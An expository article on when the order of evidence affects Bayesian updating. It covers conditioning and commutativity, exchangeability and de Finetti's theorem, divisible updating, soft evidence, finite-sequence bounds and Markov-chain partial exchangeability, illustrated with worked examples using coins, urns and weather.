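# When the order of evidence does not matter: Bayesian updating, exchangeable data and rules for uncertain evidence

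## What does it mean for an update not to depend on order?

Bayesian updating is a method for revising degrees of belief by the rules of probability. If someone is 30 per cent confident that a drug works, the method fixes how that confidence should change when evidence comes in. Statisticians use it to estimate unknown quantities from data, and philosophers study it, under the name of Bayesian epistemology, as an account of how a rational person learns. A researcher who uses it to analyse Monday's measurements and then Tuesday's usually reaches the same conclusion as a colleague who starts with Tuesday's. Whether that holds in a given case depends on the data, the updating rule and what one means by "order", because people use the word for several different things.

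A small example supplies the vocabulary. A drawer holds two coins that look alike. One is fair and the other lands heads three times out of four. Someone picks a coin without looking and asks how likely it is to be the biased one. Before any toss the sensible answer is 1/2, and that starting value is the *prior*. Each hypothesis also gives a probability to each result: heads has probability 3/4 if the coin is biased and 1/2 if it is fair. Those numbers are the *likelihoods*. Now the coin lands heads. Bayes' theorem combines prior and likelihood into the *posterior*, the belief after the data:

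P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the bar means "given". For the biased coin, the numerator is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The denominator adds the fair coin's share, 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, for a total of 5/8. The posterior is therefore 3/5.

The theorem only relates probabilities within one set. As the entry *Conditionalization*, written for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, points out, connecting beliefs at different times takes a further norm. The norm is that someone who learns E for certain, and nothing stronger than E, should replace P(H) with P(H | E). Statisticians call this *conditioning*, and philosophers call it conditionalization, or strict conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it as a procedure that sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero,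 then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to one. This preserves their ratios, so a person who was twice as confident in one surviving possibility as in another remains so.

Odds make this easier to follow. The odds of "biased" against "fair" start at 1:1. Heads is 3/2 times as probable on the biased coin as on the fair one, so a toss of heads multiplies the odds by 3/2, giving 3:2, which is the probability of 3/5 from before. The multiplier, the new odds divided by the old, is the *Bayes factor* of the update. Tails has a Bayes factor of 1/2. Heads followed by tails takes the odds from 1:1 to 3:2 to 3:4, and tails followed by heads takes them from 1:1 to 1:2 to 3:4. The probability that the coin is biased is 60 per cent after the first toss in one order and about 33 per cent in the other, but it ends at 3/7 in both.

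Three separate claims about order are all true of the coin, but in other cases some can be true while others are false. The coin example therefore doesn't show that order never matters to Bayesians.

### The same facts in a different sequence

Suppose a friend filmed both tosses. One viewer watches the first clip and then the second, and another watches them in the opposite order. Both end up knowing that toss 1 landed heads and toss 2 landed tails. Each fact is labelled with the toss it describes, and that label doesn't depend on when the viewer learns the fact.

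Conditioning always gives these two viewers the same final beliefs. Let A and B be any two propositions that can be true together, with P(A and B) greater than zero. Conditioning on A produces a new probability function, call it Q:

Q(X) = P(X and A) / P(A), for every proposition X.

Conditioning Q on B then gives

Q(H | B) = Q(H and B) / Q(B) = [P(H and A and B) / P(A)] / [P(A and B) / P(A)].

The two P(A) terms cancel, and what remains is P(H and A and B) / P(A and B). So

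P(H given A, then B) = P(H given A and B).

The right-hand side contains only the conjunction "A and B", which is the same proposition as "B and A". Learning B first and then A therefore gives the same final beliefs. Two updates *commute* when they give the same final beliefs in either order.

The derivation does not require A and B to be independent, similar, or even about the same subject. In terms of the zeroing procedure, updating on A rules out some possibilities and updating on B rules out others, and the same ones remain in either order. Jacobs (2025), in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*, regards the fact that order doesn't matter as folklore that is seldom stated outright in the literature, and attributes this to the notation. The expression P(H | E) leaves the underlying distribution implicit, so it cannot express "this distribution, updated on that, then updated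 on the other".

### The same values in a different sequence

A coin that lands heads and then tails has a different history from one that lands tails and then heads. The identity just proved does not apply to this comparison, because "toss 1 heads, toss 2 tails" is a different proposition from "toss 1 tails, toss 2 heads". For the two coins in the drawer, both histories gave the same posterior, but a quiz example shows how the order of results could matter.

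A pupil answers two questions of equal difficulty. She is either guessing, with probability 1/2 of being right each time, or learning as she goes, with probability 1/4 of being right on the first question and 3/4 on the second. The two hypotheses start at even odds. Getting the first question wrong and the second right has probability 9/16 if she is learning and 1/4 if she is guessing, so the odds become 9:4 and the probability that she is learning rises to about 69 per cent. Getting the first right and the second wrong has probability 1/16 if she is learning and 1/4 if she is guessing, so the odds become 1:4 and the probability falls to 20 per cent. The conclusions are very different even though she gets one answer right and one wrong in both cases. But a teacher can mark the questions in either order without changing the result. In the first case, "question 1 wrong" and "question 2 right"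 each multiply the odds by 3/2, which gives 9:4 whichever the teacher reads first.

What the coin has and the quiz lacks is *exchangeability*. Informally, a sequence is exchangeable for someone if the positions in it are uninformative to that person: only the tally of values matters. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, give the formal version. Random quantities X₁, …, Xₙ are exchangeable if their joint probability is unchanged under every permutation of the labels, that is, if

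(X₁, …, Xₙ) has the same distribution as (X_σ(1), …, X_σ(n))

for every permutation σ of 1, …, n. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if this holds for every permutation that moves only finitely many positions. With three binary results, as Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, illustrates, the sequences 011, 101 and 110 must all get the same probability. That is a heavy restriction. To specify the probabilities of every possible run of ten binary results takes 1,023 numbers in general. Under exchangeability it takes ten.

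Draws from an urn are the standard example. Suppose an urn holds three white balls and two black ones, and someone draws three without putting any back. The probability of white, white, black is 3/5 × 2/4 × 2/3 = 1/5. The probability of white, black, white is also 3/5 × 2/4 × 2/3 = 1/5, and that of black, white, white is 2/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/5. The draws are exchangeable but not independent, since a white ball on the first draw lowers the chance of white on the second from 3/5 to 1/2. Someone who doesn't know the mix of colours shouldn't treat the draws as independent, because then no number of white balls could change their forecast for the next one.

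Fortini and Petrone use an urn to illustrate a point that goes back to Bruno de Finetti, the Italian probabilist whose work put exchangeability at the centre of Bayesian statistics. Exchangeability expresses the information of the person judging the sequence, not a physical property of the sequence itself. The urn's contents are fixed, and nobody drew them from a prior. Someone who thinks the balls are well mixed will judge the draws exchangeable, but someone who watched the white balls go into the same urn last, on top, will not. Poirier likewise calls exchangeability a restriction on one's beliefs about reality, to which "true" and "false" don't apply.

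The course notes *Exchangeable beliefs* offer a good test of whether you hold this judgement: how upset would you be if somebody shuffled the data and lost the original order? Suppose you have a record of a share price's daily rises and falls over 1,000 days, and another of whether haematite is present in each of 1,000 similar rocks from one crater on Mars. Item 735 is missing from each record, and you may see 100 of the others to help you guess it. For the share you would want the days around day 735, so you would mind if the record had been shuffled. For the rocks, any 100 chosen unsystematically would do. According to the notes, even the rocks' order might carry some information, but the assumption is that using it would gain too little to be worthwhile.

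A contributor to *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a discussion on a statistics blog, calls exchangeability unreasonable to believe, though it may be helpful in an analysis. Someone who assumes it for binary data is committed in advance to treating fifty zeros followed by fifty ones exactly like the same hundred digits scrambled, yet almost anyone who saw the first pattern would start to wonder whether the order mattered. Poirier, by contrast, repeats a remark from a 1995 textbook by Gelman and colleagues that "ignorance implies exchangeability", meaning that the less one knows to distinguish the items, the safer the assumption is. The two positions are closer than they seem. Ignorance justifies giving every ordering the same probability before the data arrive, but it doesn't justify the step the critic objects to, which is ruling out with certainty every hypothesis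 under which the order would matter.

### When order is itself information

Sometimes the posterior should depend on the order of the values. A driver who sees a traffic light turn from red to green drives on, but stops if the colours come in the other order. A driver who treated the colours as exchangeable would hold the same belief about the light's current colour in both cases, and might drive through a red light.

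The claim about labelled facts still holds in this example. "The light was red at 12:00" and "the light was green at 12:01" lead to the same belief about the light at 12:02 whichever of them a passenger mentions first. If the driver leaves out the times, conditioning on "the light is red" makes that proposition certain. Conditioning never lowers a certainty, so "the light is green" stays at probability zero, and the driver can't condition on it when the light changes. The Blackwell entry describes the same difficulty with "today is Thursday", a belief that is rightly certain on Thursday but that conditioning would carry over into Friday. Putting the date or time into the proposition avoids the problem in these cases.

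Changing the order of evidence can also change what there is to learn. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, imagine a pundit who gives a serious opinion if you interview him first, but who is so offended at coming second that he adopts wild views. The two orders therefore give you different opinions to learn from. In an example from Jacobs, a reader told first that Alice is sick and then that Bob visits her may think better of Bob than a reader told the same facts in the reverse order. Jacobs treats this as a mismatch between human minds and Bayesian updating. But part of the effect may be consistent with Bayesian updating, because what a speaker mentions first is usually a clue to what happened first, and a Bayesian listener can condition on that clue. If the effect persists when readers know that the sentences were shuffled at random, the mismatch is real.

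### One piece at a time or all at once

The remaining claim, *sequential coherence*, is that updating on the data piece by piece gives the same result as updating once on all of it. Economists call this divisibility. Conditioning has this property by the identity above, since updating on A and then on B gives the same result as updating once on "A and B".

*Divisible Updating* (Cripps, 2018) gives an example of a rule that lacks this property. A person waits for a bus, unsure whether the service is good or bad. The chance that no bus comes in a given period is 0.2 if the service is good and 0.8 if it is bad, and the person starts with a 50 per cent belief that it is good. The person updates conservatively, each time moving only halfway from the old belief to the Bayesian posterior. (Cripps leaves the fraction and the chances general; these values are for illustration.) After one period without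 a bus, the Bayesian posterior is 20 per cent, and the person moves to 35. After a second, the posterior computed from 35 is about 12 per cent, and the person moves to about 23. Someone else with the same prior and the same rule arrives late, learns that two periods have passed without a bus, and updates once. The Bayesian posterior is then about 6 per cent, and moving halfway from 50 gives about 28. The two people have the same information but different beliefs. Order cannot explain the difference, because swapping two identical observations changes nothing.

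So a rule can violate sequential coherence even where there is no order to reverse. Cripps notes that under a divisible rule, a person who updates on a bundle of signals one by one reaches the same final belief in any order, because every order must agree with a single update on the whole bundle. The converse fails, because Cripps mentions a rule, axiomatised by Zhao in 2016, that gives the same result whatever the order of independent events but isn't divisible.

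With a divisible rule, a person needs to carry forward only their current belief, because it summarises everything they have learned. Without one, the same history can lead to many different beliefs, and to predict which one a person holds, an economist would need a further theory of when that person stopped to update. Meacham (2015), in *Understanding Conditionalization*, finds a related choice in how to read the norm itself. It can be a rule to apply each time evidence arrives, or a rule linking the beliefs at the start and end of any interval to the total evidence received in between. The two readings agree for a person who learns separate facts for certain. An interval reading of any other rule is consistent only if the result is the same however one divides the interval.

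### When the evidence is uncertain

So far, the evidence has always been a proposition that someone learns for certain. This makes "the same evidence in another order" easy to understand, because "toss 2 landed tails" is the same proposition whenever someone learns it and whatever they believed beforehand. Often, though, evidence changes the probability of a proposition without making it certain. This is called *soft evidence*. For example, someone who glimpses a piece of cloth in poor light may come away thinking that it is probably green but could be blue.

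Suppose the glimpse raises the probability of green from 50 to 80 per cent. If the same glimpse had come after something else had lowered the probability to 20 per cent, the result would depend on what we take the same evidence to be. If the glimpse is evidence that puts green at 80 per cent, the probability would again end at 80. If it is evidence that quadruples the odds, it would take them from 1:4 to 1:1, and the probability to 50 per cent. Both descriptions fit the original update, which took the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, but whether a pair of updates commutes can depend on which one is used.

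A third possibility is to identify the evidence with the experience itself, such as the particular look of the cloth, and let its effect vary with what the person already believes. Meacham's example is a figure seen through a window in bad light who resembles a friend. If you expect the friend to visit, the sight might reasonably leave you fairly sure that the friend is outside. If you believe the friend is abroad, it should leave you much less sure. On this view, the same sight can justify different new probabilities in different sequences, and the multiplier need not stay fixed either. Jeffrey's rule, the best-known proposal for soft evidence, takes the new probabilities as its input. If those are held fixed, its results can depend on order.

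## Why do exchangeable data give the same posterior in any order?

There are two ways to prove that exchangeable data give the same posterior in any order. One proof uses a parameter, an unknown quantity behind the data such as a coin's chance of landing heads. The other uses only the probabilities of the data. De Finetti's theorem shows that the two proofs cover the same cases for infinite sequences. For finite sequences, the proof without a parameter covers more cases.

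### The proof with a parameter

Call the parameter θ, and let π(θ) be the prior. Suppose that, for anyone who knew θ, the data would be independent draws from a single distribution p(x | θ). After the first item, x₁, Bayes' theorem gives

π(θ | x₁) = p(x₁ | θ) π(θ) / m(x₁), where m(x₁) = ∫ p(x₁ | θ) π(θ) dθ.

The number m(x₁) is the normalising constant, which makes the posterior sum to one. It is also the probability of x₁, averaged over the prior. When x₂ arrives, the posterior takes the place of the prior:

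π(θ | x₁, x₂) = p(x₂ | θ) π(θ | x₁) / m(x₂ | x₁), where m(x₂ | x₁) = ∫ p(x₂ | θ) π(θ | x₁) dθ.

Now substitute the first line into the second. The numerator acquires a factor of 1/m(x₁). So does the denominator, because its integral also contains π(θ | x₁). The two factors cancel, leaving

π(θ | x₁, x₂) = p(x₁ | θ) p(x₂ | θ) π(θ) / ∫ p(x₁ | θ) p(x₂ | θ) π(θ) dθ.

Swapping x₁ and x₂ changes the order of multiplication in the numerator and denominator, which leaves both unchanged. The same cancellation happens at every later step, so after n items the posterior is the prior times n likelihoods, divided by one constant. Blomstedt, Mesquita and colleagues (2019) give this proof in *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses* for a wider rule that also accepts probability distributions as data.

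The second normalising constant is m(x₂ | x₁), which is easy to mistake for m(x₂). The proof in *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a chapter of the textbook Bayes Rules!, makes this mistake and assumes that the data are independent even for someone who doesn't know θ. Its conclusion is right, but if the data were independent in that sense, we could learn nothing about later items from earlier ones. Tosses of an unfamiliar coin, for example, are independent only given θ.

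The proof assumes that, given θ, the data are independent and all have the same distribution. Independence means that the factor for x₂ doesn't depend on x₁, and the shared distribution means that the factor for a value doesn't depend on its position. The pupil's quiz answers met the first assumption but not the second, so rearranging the right and wrong answers changed the conclusion.

If the data are not independent given θ, one can still update in steps, but the second likelihood has to take account of the first item. In *ab posteriori ad priori*, the astrostatistician Tom Loredo writes this likelihood as p(D₂ | H, D₁), the probability of the second data set given both the hypothesis and the first data set. He was answering a question about BEHR, a program for analysing X-ray sources, whose results seemed to depend on the order in which it took the data sets. This happened because the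 program approximated each posterior before using it as the next prior. The theorem applies to exact posteriors, so approximating between steps can make the result depend on the order.

### Three tosses by two paths

Let θ be a coin's chance of landing heads, and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Beta distributions are convenient priors for θ. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(b−1). A toss of 1 multiplies this by θ, which raises a by one, and a toss of 0 multiplies it by 1 − θ, which raises b by one. Under Beta(a, b), the probability that the next toss is 1 is a / (a + b).

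Suppose the prior is Beta(2,2), which is symmetric and peaks at 1/2, and the tosses come out 1, 0, 1. The table compares the updates in this order with those in the order 1, 1, 0.

| | Tosses 1, 0, 1 | Chance that the next is 1 | Tosses 1, 1, 0 | Chance that the next is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any toss | Beta(2,2) | 1/2 | Beta(2,2) | 1/2 |
| After one toss | Beta(3,2) | 3/5 | Beta(3,2) | 3/5 |
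| After two tosses | Beta(3,3) | 1/2 | Beta(4,2) | 2/3 |
| After three tosses | Beta(4,3) | 4/7 | Beta(4,3) | 4/7 |

The remaining order, 0, 1, 1, goes through Beta(2,3) and Beta(3,3) and also ends at Beta(4,3). Each normalising constant is the probability of a toss given the tosses before it, so we can read the constants off the table. They are 1/2, 2/5 and 1/2 on the first path, and 1/2, 3/5 and 1/3 on the second. Both products are 1/10, the probability of any particular sequence with two heads and one tail. The prior density is 6θ(1−θ), so the posterior density on both paths is 6θ(1−θ) × θ²(1−θ) ÷ (1/10) = 60θ³(1−θ)², which is the density of Beta(4,3).

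Data that arrive in batches work the same way. Bayes Rules! takes Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which 26 of 40 participants delivered the most severe shock, and splits the results over three days: 1 of 10, then 17 of 20, then 8 of 10. An imaginary psychologist starts from Beta(1,10), expecting few people to obey. Her average estimate of the proportion who would obey moves to 10 per cent after the first day, then 46, then 53. With the days reversed, it moves to 43, then 63, then 53. Her estimates along the way depend on the order, but she finishes at Beta(27,24) either way, as she would have by analysing all 40 participants at once.

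### Only the counts matter

In the coin example, the final posterior depends on the data only through the numbers of heads and tails. These counts are a *sufficient statistic*, meaning they contain all the information in the data about θ. For binary data, a result is unaffected by order exactly when it depends only on the counts, because two sequences of equal length can be rearranged into each other if and only if they have the same number of ones. With k possible values, the sufficient statistic is a list of k counts.

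Measurements on a continuous scale leave much more to remember, because ignoring their order still means keeping every value. In *Extendable MDL*, Harremoës (2013) distinguishes the condition that predictions ignore the order of past observations from the stronger condition that they depend only on the average. The readings 1 and 9 have the same average as 5 and 5, but anyone unsure how widely the readings scatter should predict differently after seeing each pair. Fortini and Petrone connect such shorter summaries with parametric models. Under suitable conditions, judging that a few numbers suffice for prediction amounts to judging that a few parameters describe the data.

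When two hypotheses each fix the chance of heads, logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum. For the drawer with one fair coin and one biased towards heads,

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + h × log(3/2) + t × log(1/2),

where h and t are the numbers of heads and tails. In base 2, each head adds about 0.585 to the log-odds of "biased" and each tail subtracts 1. After one of each, the total is −0.415, which corresponds to the odds of 3:4 found earlier.

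When a hypothesis leaves θ open, the Bayes factor for each toss depends on the tosses before it. If we compare "θ is unknown, with prior Beta(2,2)" with "the coin is exactly fair", the tosses 1, 0, 1 have Bayes factors of 1, 4/5 and 1 for the open hypothesis. In the order 1, 1, 0, the factors are 1, 6/5 and 2/3. The total evidence is the same in both orders, with a product of 4/5, but the single tail contributes a factor of 4/5 in the first order and 2/3 in the second.

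This matters when people combine studies. In an example from Bayesian Spectacles' *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II*, batch A favours one hypothesis by a factor of 5.33, while batches A and B together favour its rival by a factor of 2.71. Batch B, analysed after updating on batch A, must favour the rival by 2.71 × 5.33, about 14.44. Analysing batch B from scratch would give a very different Bayes factor, and multiplying it by batch A's factor would give the wrong total.

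### The proof without a parameter

Now drop θ, and suppose only that someone's joint probability for n + 1 values doesn't change when the values change places. The definition of conditional probability gives their prediction for the last value:

P(next is y | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁, …, xₙ, y) / p(x₁, …, xₙ).

Shuffling the first n values doesn't change the numerator, because exchangeability covers permutations that leave the last value in place. The denominator is the numerator summed over every possible y, so it doesn't change either. The prediction therefore doesn't depend on the order of the past values, and the same argument works for several future values at once.

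The urn with three white balls and two black shows this at work. White then black has probability 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10, and white, black, white has probability 1/5, so the chance of white on the third draw is 1/5 ÷ 3/10 = 2/3. Black then white has probability 2/5 × 3/4 = 3/10, and the third draw again has a 2/3 chance of being white. The argument needed no prior, no infinite sequence and no independence of any kind. (Predictions that ignore past order don't by themselves make a sequence exchangeable, since the converse needs a further condition on future values.)

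Exchangeability guarantees that the order of the data does not affect predictions of further items in the sequence, but it does not guarantee this for every hypothesis. The posterior for a hypothesis H is P(H and data) / P(data), and exchangeability ensures only that the denominator does not depend on order. For the same to be true of the numerator, the data must be exchangeable given H. Suppose an urn holds one white ball and one black, and H is "the white ball comes out first". White–black and black–white each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable, but the first sequence makes H certain and the second refutes it. Exchangeable data give the same posterior in any order for hypotheses that treat all positions alike, such as what the urn contains or what the next item will be.

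Symmetry of the joint probability is also easy to lose. *Restricting exchangeable nonparametric distributions* (Williamson, Ghahramani and colleagues, 2018) describes three urns that each start with one red ball and one blue. Each round, someone draws a ball from each urn and returns it with another of the same colour. These rounds are exchangeable, but they are no longer exchangeable if the rule permits only rounds in which exactly one urn yields red and rescales the permitted probabilities to sum to one at each round. Under that rule, the red ball comes from urn 1, then urn 1, then urn 2 with probability 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/11, about 2.0 per cent, but from urn 1, then urn 2, then urn 1 with probability 1/3 × 1/6 × 3/7, about 2.4 per cent.

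The rescaling has destroyed exchangeability because the constants in the restricted urns, each of which depends on the earlier rounds, multiply to a number that depends on the sequence. Bayes' normalising constants also depend on earlier data, but they multiply to the joint probability of all the data, which is the same in every order when the data are exchangeable, so the posterior does not depend on the order.

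### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti's representation theorem connects the two proofs. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) dates the binary version to a 1929 paper in the proceedings of a 1928 congress in Bologna. Alvarez-Melis and Broderick (2015) translated that paper into English as *The characteristic function of a random phenomenon*. De Finetti extended the result to real numbers in 1937, and Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage generalised it further in 1955.

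Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024) state the binary version in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*. An infinite sequence of zeros and ones is exchangeable if and only if there is a probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every sequence x₁, …, xₙ containing s ones,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θ^s (1−θ)^(n−s) dμ(θ).

Each sequence has only one such μ. The expression under the integral is the probability that n independent tosses of a coin with chance θ would give exactly that sequence of results, and the integral averages this probability over θ with weights given by μ. Statisticians call such a sequence a mixture of independent, identically distributed sequences.

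One half of the theorem is immediate, since the formula contains s and n but not the order of the values. The other half is surprising, because it starts from someone who has no parameter in mind and judges only that order is irrelevant, however long the sequence becomes. This person's probabilities are exactly those of someone who believes in an unknown θ, treats the tosses as independent given θ, and has the prior μ. For infinite sequences, then, the assumption behind the parameter-free proof implies everything that the proof with a parameter assumed.

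In Fortini and Petrone's version of the theorem, the proportion of ones converges, with probability one, to a limit. This limit serves as θ, and the prior is a belief about its value. Reordering a finite number of values doesn't change the limit, so no position has a special role in a hypothesis about θ, and the hypothesis's posterior can't depend on order. Fortini and Petrone warn against reading the formula as a claim that nature draws the data from some true distribution.

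The result also holds for many kinds of data other than zeros and ones. Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, assumes only that the values belong to a Borel space. Hewitt and Savage believed that every space important in applied science satisfies this technical condition. Mathematicians have constructed spaces for which the theorem fails.

### Exchangeable draws that are not a mixture

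The urn with one white ball and one black shows that exchangeable draws needn't be a mixture of independent draws. Gavalakis and colleagues give a short proof by the statistician Persi Diaconis. Suppose some μ represented the two draws. Two whites never occur, so the average of θ² under μ would have to be zero, which forces θ to be 0 with certainty. Two blacks never occur either, so the average of (1−θ)² would have to be zero, which forces θ to be 1 with certainty. These requirements contradict each other, so no μ can represent the draws.

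More generally, draws from an urn without replacement can't be represented by de Finetti's mixture, because drawing a white ball lowers the chance of white on the next draw. In a mixture, a white ball can't lower that chance, because it is either evidence for higher values of θ or no evidence at all. The five-ball urn shows that predictions can be independent of the order of past draws even without such a mixture.

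The theorem fails here because the sequences can't be extended indefinitely and stay exchangeable. With the two-ball urn, even a third draw is impossible. For the sequence to stay exchangeable, every pair of draws would have to differ in colour, as the first two do, but among three draws from two colours at least two must match.

Tang (2023) recounts in *Finite and infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* that every finite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of draws without replacement from urns. The urn's unknown contents take the place of θ, and updating follows Loredo's formula, with each likelihood depending on the earlier draws. In the five-ball urn, the factors for white then black differed from those for black then white, but the product was 3/10 both times.

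### How close a finite sequence comes to a mixture

Statisticians routinely use a parameter and independent draws for finite populations, so it matters how large the error is. Diaconis and David Freedman answered this in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). Take the first k items of an exchangeable sequence of length n, and measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. Some mixture of independent draws lies within

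k(k−1) / 2n

of the true distribution of those k items. If the items can take only c different values, there is also a bound of ck/n. Tang gives the bounds in these units. The 1980 paper has figures twice as large, because it defines the distance as double the gap.

The first bound comes from comparing draws with and without replacement. Given the collection of n values, the first k items are draws without replacement from an urn containing them. Draws with replacement differ from these only if they pick the same ball twice. There are k(k−1)/2 pairs of draws, and each pair has a 1/n chance of picking the same ball, so the chance of any repeat is at most k(k−1)/(2n). Averaging over the possible urns gives the bound. In an infinite exchangeable sequence, n can be arbitrarily large while k stays fixed, so the gap shrinks to zero, and the finite result leads back to de Finetti's theorem.

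For the two-ball urn, k and n are both 2 and the bound is 1/2. The gap is that large because the two draws always differ in colour, while independent draws, or any mixture of them, differ with probability at most 1/2. For ten yes-or-no answers from a population of 10,000 voters, the bound of ck/n is 0.002, which is too small to matter in a poll. For 1,000 answers from the same voters it is 0.2. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* cites a matching lower bound for an urn that is half red and half black, where the gap grows roughly in proportion to the fraction of the balls drawn. Gavalakis and colleagues prove a similar result for KL divergence, another measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Their bound is k(k−1) / 2(n−k+1), however many values the items can take.

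Vovk gives an example in which the whole sequence is far from any mixture. Shuffling the numbers 1 to 7 gives an exchangeable sequence in which all seven numbers are certain to differ. If seven numbers came independently from any single distribution, the chance that they would be 1 to 7 in some order is at most 7!/7⁷, about 0.6 per cent, and mixing distributions can't raise this limit. Shuffling a data set therefore always makes it exchangeable, but doesn't make the items independent. These gaps measure the error in replacing an urn with a parameter. They don't affect the claim about order, which holds exactly for both the urn and the mixture.

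### Events of probability zero

Every proof here divides by the probability of the data, so none applies when that probability is zero. This causes little trouble for discrete data, because exchangeability gives all rearrangements of a sequence the same probability, so either every order has a posterior or none does. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero in every order. Bayes Rules! describes a hypothetical researcher who is certain that at most a quarter of people would obey an order to harm someone. After 8 of 10 participants obey, the researcher's posterior still lies entirely below 0.25, and it would even after a billion participants.

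Continuous measurements are harder, because each exact reading has probability zero and the elementary formula for conditioning doesn't apply. Statisticians usually use densities instead. With a density for each value of θ, the posterior is again proportional to the prior times a product, and it is the same in every order wherever the normalising constant is positive and finite. But the axioms of probability determine a conditional distribution only up to a set of outcomes with total probability zero. A statistician could adopt the usual posterior except when the readings are exactly 2.0 and 3.0, and then choose one posterior if 2.0 came first and another if 3.0 did. This would not change any probability the statistician had assigned beforehand. For this reason Fortini and Petrone state their limit theorems as holding with probability one. For continuous data, the claim that order doesn't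 matter also holds only with probability one, unless one also requires the posterior to come from the density formula.

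## When does a Bayesian's conclusion depend on the order of the data?

Exchangeability is usually the wrong assumption when one value affects the next. In most places a wet day makes the next day more likely to be wet, so three wet days in a row are different evidence from three wet days scattered through a week. Someone who builds this dependence into a model still updates by Bayes' theorem, but the posterior can now depend on the order in which the values occurred.

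### Wet days and dry days

A *Markov chain* is a sequence in which the chance of each value depends only on the value before it. Write 1 for a wet day and 0 for a dry one. The chain has two unknown quantities, the chance of rain after a dry day and the chance of rain after a wet day. They belong to the two rows of its *transition matrix*, a table with a row for each current value and a column for each next value. Suppose a forecaster gives each row an independent uniform prior, Beta(1,1). Days that follow a dry day then work like tosses of one coin, and days that follow a wet day like tosses of another. If today's value is x, the chance that tomorrow is wet is

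(1 + number of times 1 has followed x) / (2 + number of times any value has followed x).

This is a special case of an urn scheme in the review by Fortini and Petrone. The table applies it to two histories with two wet days each.

| | 0011 | 0101 |
|---|---|---|
| Dry to dry | 1 | 0 |
| Dry to wet | 1 | 2 |
| Wet to dry | 0 | 1 |
| Wet to wet | 1 | 0 |
| Chance that the next day is wet | 2/3 | 1/3 |

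Both histories end on a wet day. In 0011, the only earlier wet day was followed by another wet day, so the chance of rain is (1 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 2/3. In 0101, it was followed by a dry day, so the chance is 1/3. A forecaster who assumed exchangeability, with a uniform prior on a single chance of rain, would give 1/2 in both cases. Neither forecaster's answer would change if they learned the four dated facts in another order.

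A forecaster can give each of the two models a prior probability, instead of choosing one in advance, and update on the data. The data can strongly favour one model. Suppose they are fifty zeros followed by fifty ones, the pattern that one critic of exchangeability had in mind. Given that the first value is 0, the Markov chain gives the rest a probability of 1/127,500, and the single unknown chance gives it about 2 × 10⁻³¹. The Bayes factor is about 4 × 10²⁵ in favour of the chain, so even someone who gave the chain a prior probability of one in a billion billion would end up nearly certain of it. If the same digits come in 25 runs of zeros and 25 runs of ones, about as many runs as a random shuffle would produce, the Bayes factor is about 4 in favour of the single chance.

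### Counting transitions instead of values

Some reorderings make no difference even in the Markov chain. The sequences 0010 and 0100 both start at 0, and each contains one step from 0 to 0, one from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0. Given the starting value, each has probability 1/12, and both lead to the same posterior.

This is a case of *partial exchangeability*, which de Finetti introduced for trials of several types. Fortini and Petrone recount his example of two coins. If the coins look exactly alike, someone might judge all the tosses exchangeable. If they look almost alike, tosses of one still affect beliefs about the other, but in a "less direct manner". The joint probability then depends only on each coin's tally of heads and tails, so it stays the same when one permutes each coin's results separately, but it can change when results move from one coin to the other.

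To apply this to a Markov chain, we can list the values that follow each 0 separately from those that follow each 1. In 0010, the values after 0 are 0 then 1, and in 0100 they are 1 then 0. The value after 1 is 0 in both. The two sequences therefore differ only in the order of two tosses of the "after a dry day" coin.

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman stated the symmetry directly, requiring two sequences to have the same probability whenever they share a starting value and the number of transitions of each kind, which together determine the last value. They then proved a counterpart to de Finetti's theorem. If a sequence with this symmetry is certain to return to its starting value infinitely often, it is a mixture of Markov chains, and the mixing weights act as a prior on the transition matrix.

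The result can fail if the sequence doesn't keep returning to its starting state. For example, a machine might always show 0 for exactly three periods and then 1 for ever. No other sequence has the same start and the same number of each transition, so the symmetry holds trivially. But a Markov chain that starts at 0 and stays there with chance p begins 0001 with probability p²(1−p), which is at most 4/27. No mixture of chains can therefore make that beginning certain.

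### What exchangeability requires of predictions

A statistician can also specify a model without any parameter, by stating a probability for the first item, then for the second given the first, and so on. Any such choice defines exactly one joint distribution. Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini worked out in 2000 which choices make an infinite sequence exchangeable. As Fortini and Petrone state the result, two conditions must hold at every stage, including before any data:

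- *Symmetry in the past*: the prediction for the next item doesn't change when the past items are permuted.
- *Swappable futures*: given the past, the next two items are as likely to fall in A and then B as in B and then A, for any sets A and B.

For binary data, swappable futures means that "1 then 0" and "0 then 1" are always equally likely to come next.

Data need not be exchangeable even if every prediction is symmetric in the past, meaning that reordering the earlier values would not change the prediction. Suppose that P(X₁ = 1) = 0.5, that P(X₂ = 1) is 0.5 after a 1 and 0.9 after a 0, and that all later predictions depend only on the tallies of 0s and 1s. Every prediction is then symmetric in the past, because a single past value has only one order. But the sequence 10 has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while 01 has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

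This person's forecasts still don't depend on the order of past values. The probability of any future run is a product of one-step predictions, none of which depends on the order of the values before it. So exchangeability is sufficient for order-free forecasting but not necessary. The asymmetry appears when the person infers an earlier value from a later one. If they know only that the first value was 1, they give the second a 50 per cent chance of being 1, but if they know only that the second was 1, they give the first a chance of 0.25/0.70, or about 36 per cent.

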